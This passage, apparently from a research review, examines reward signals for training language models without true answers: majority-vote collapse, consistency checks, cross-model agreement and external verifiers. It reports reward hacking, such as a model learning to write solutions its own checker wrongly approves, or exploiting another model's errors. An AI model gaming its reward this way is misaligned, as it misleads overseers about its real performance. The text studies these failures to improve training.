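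He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of questions changes the model's behaviour only on those questions. After 600 steps, they measured a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model of 0.057 with 32 questions and about twice that with 512. That seems a small difference to explain why one run stays stable and the other collapses. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* offers another explanation, that the model becomes confident on a small set before a shared bias has time to grow. In either case, wrong answers to individual questions can still lock in, and a small set limits how much the model can learn.

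He et al. call the time of collapse the Model Collapse Step and propose using it to test a model before its main training. If a model's favoured answers are mostly right, strengthening its preference for them should keep the majority-vote reward aligned with the true reward for longer. A late collapse therefore suggests that the model's confidence correlates with correctness.

With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models reached this point after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. Testing them took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for full training on true answers. The order of the models stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed the settings, and it predicted the gains from training on true answers at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between a model's chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts and its chance in one.

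The seven results fall into two groups, one at 14 to 22 steps and the other at 112 to 195. They are good evidence that the test separates weak starting models from strong ones, but weaker evidence that it can rank models within a group. The test also requires known answers, and it doesn't identify the questions on which a model is confidently wrong.

### Checks kept out of training

Training on a fixed set of consistency checks rewards a model only for satisfying those checks. Paleka and colleagues proposed evaluating forecasters on checks left out of training, on randomly sampled checks, or on checks designed to expose inconsistencies. For example, a developer could train a forecaster on negations and rewordings and test it on conditional probabilities.

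Nobody seems to have tested directly whether such checks keep a consistency score informative during training. The closest evidence is from Paleka and colleagues' negation repair, which made the forecasts less accurate. An evaluator who looked only at negations would have seen a large improvement and missed a problem that the conditional check would have revealed.

New consistency checks make narrow shortcuts, such as subtracting the first answer from 100%, less useful. But if the developer repeatedly selects models by their results on the new checks, those checks also become part of the optimisation. Consistency checks cannot expose the forecaster with the invented history, however many are added, because its answers are consistent.

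### Agreement between different models

Samples from one model share its systematic errors, so a second model may provide evidence that more samples cannot. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. A second model is therefore more useful when its errors are more independent of the first model's.

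Suppose two models both correctly answer the same 70 of 100 questions, and the first model consistently gives the same wrong answer to each of another ten. If the second model repeats one of those ten errors and the models agree on nothing else, 70 of their 71 shared answers are right, or 99%. If it repeats five, 93% are right. Agreement is still useful in the second case, but it also counts in favour of the five wrong answers.

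In Tan and colleagues' study, Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made consistently. But that is far more than chance would produce if wrong answers were spread over many possibilities, so the errors were correlated. Models that learn from much of the same text probably share some misconceptions. The figure is for one pair of models, and other pairs may share more or fewer errors.

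How the models' votes are combined also matters. In RLCCF, a method from He and colleagues, several models vote, and each model's votes count in proportion to how many of its samples gave its most common answer. Suppose three models answer a question ten times each. The first gives the same wrong answer every time, while the other two each give the right answer six times and scatter their remaining answers. In a plain vote, the right answer wins by 12 to 10. With the weights, the wrong answer wins by 100 points (10 × 10) to 72 (2 × 6 × 6), because the method gives the most influence to the most consistent model, even when that model is wrong.

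Training may also reduce the models' independence. If each model learns from a joint vote, their answers become more alike, and so may their errors. A second model that isn't trained this way avoids this problem, but if the first model trains for the second's approval, it may learn to exploit the second's mistakes.

### Checking answers outside the model

Some problems are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check. Software can run a program on test cases, check a formal proof line by line, or compare a proposed integral with numerical values. He et al. argue that rewards from such checks are more promising for long training than rewards from agreement, because a compiler or proof checker does not change as the model does. Even if every sample contains the same error, the check can still reject them all.

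Their own experiment is a weaker test of this idea, because the model checked its own answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. During training, each model wrote a solution and then judged, in response to a second prompt, whether it was correct. Both models became more accurate than they did when trained with a reward for confidence.

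The accuracy of the model's verdicts fell around step 200, as the model apparently learned to write solutions that it wrongly approved. Accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. The recovery is encouraging because agreement-based rewards usually became less accurate once they began to fail. The model's ability to follow instructions also seemed to matter. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from just above 60% to over 80% with either of two checking prompts, but the base model learned with only one.

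These results are preliminary. The models were small, the puzzle was unusually easy to check, and the comparison did not include majority voting. A short program could have checked every solution without error. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes improve by checking its own work, but it doesn't measure how much an independent check would add.

Independent checks also have gaps. A program can pass every test and still fail on a case that the tests don't cover, and a more capable model may be better at finding such gaps. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the original problem. Many questions have no quick check. The outcome of a forecast is good evidence because the model can't control it, but the outcome of a forecast about 2040 won't be known until then.
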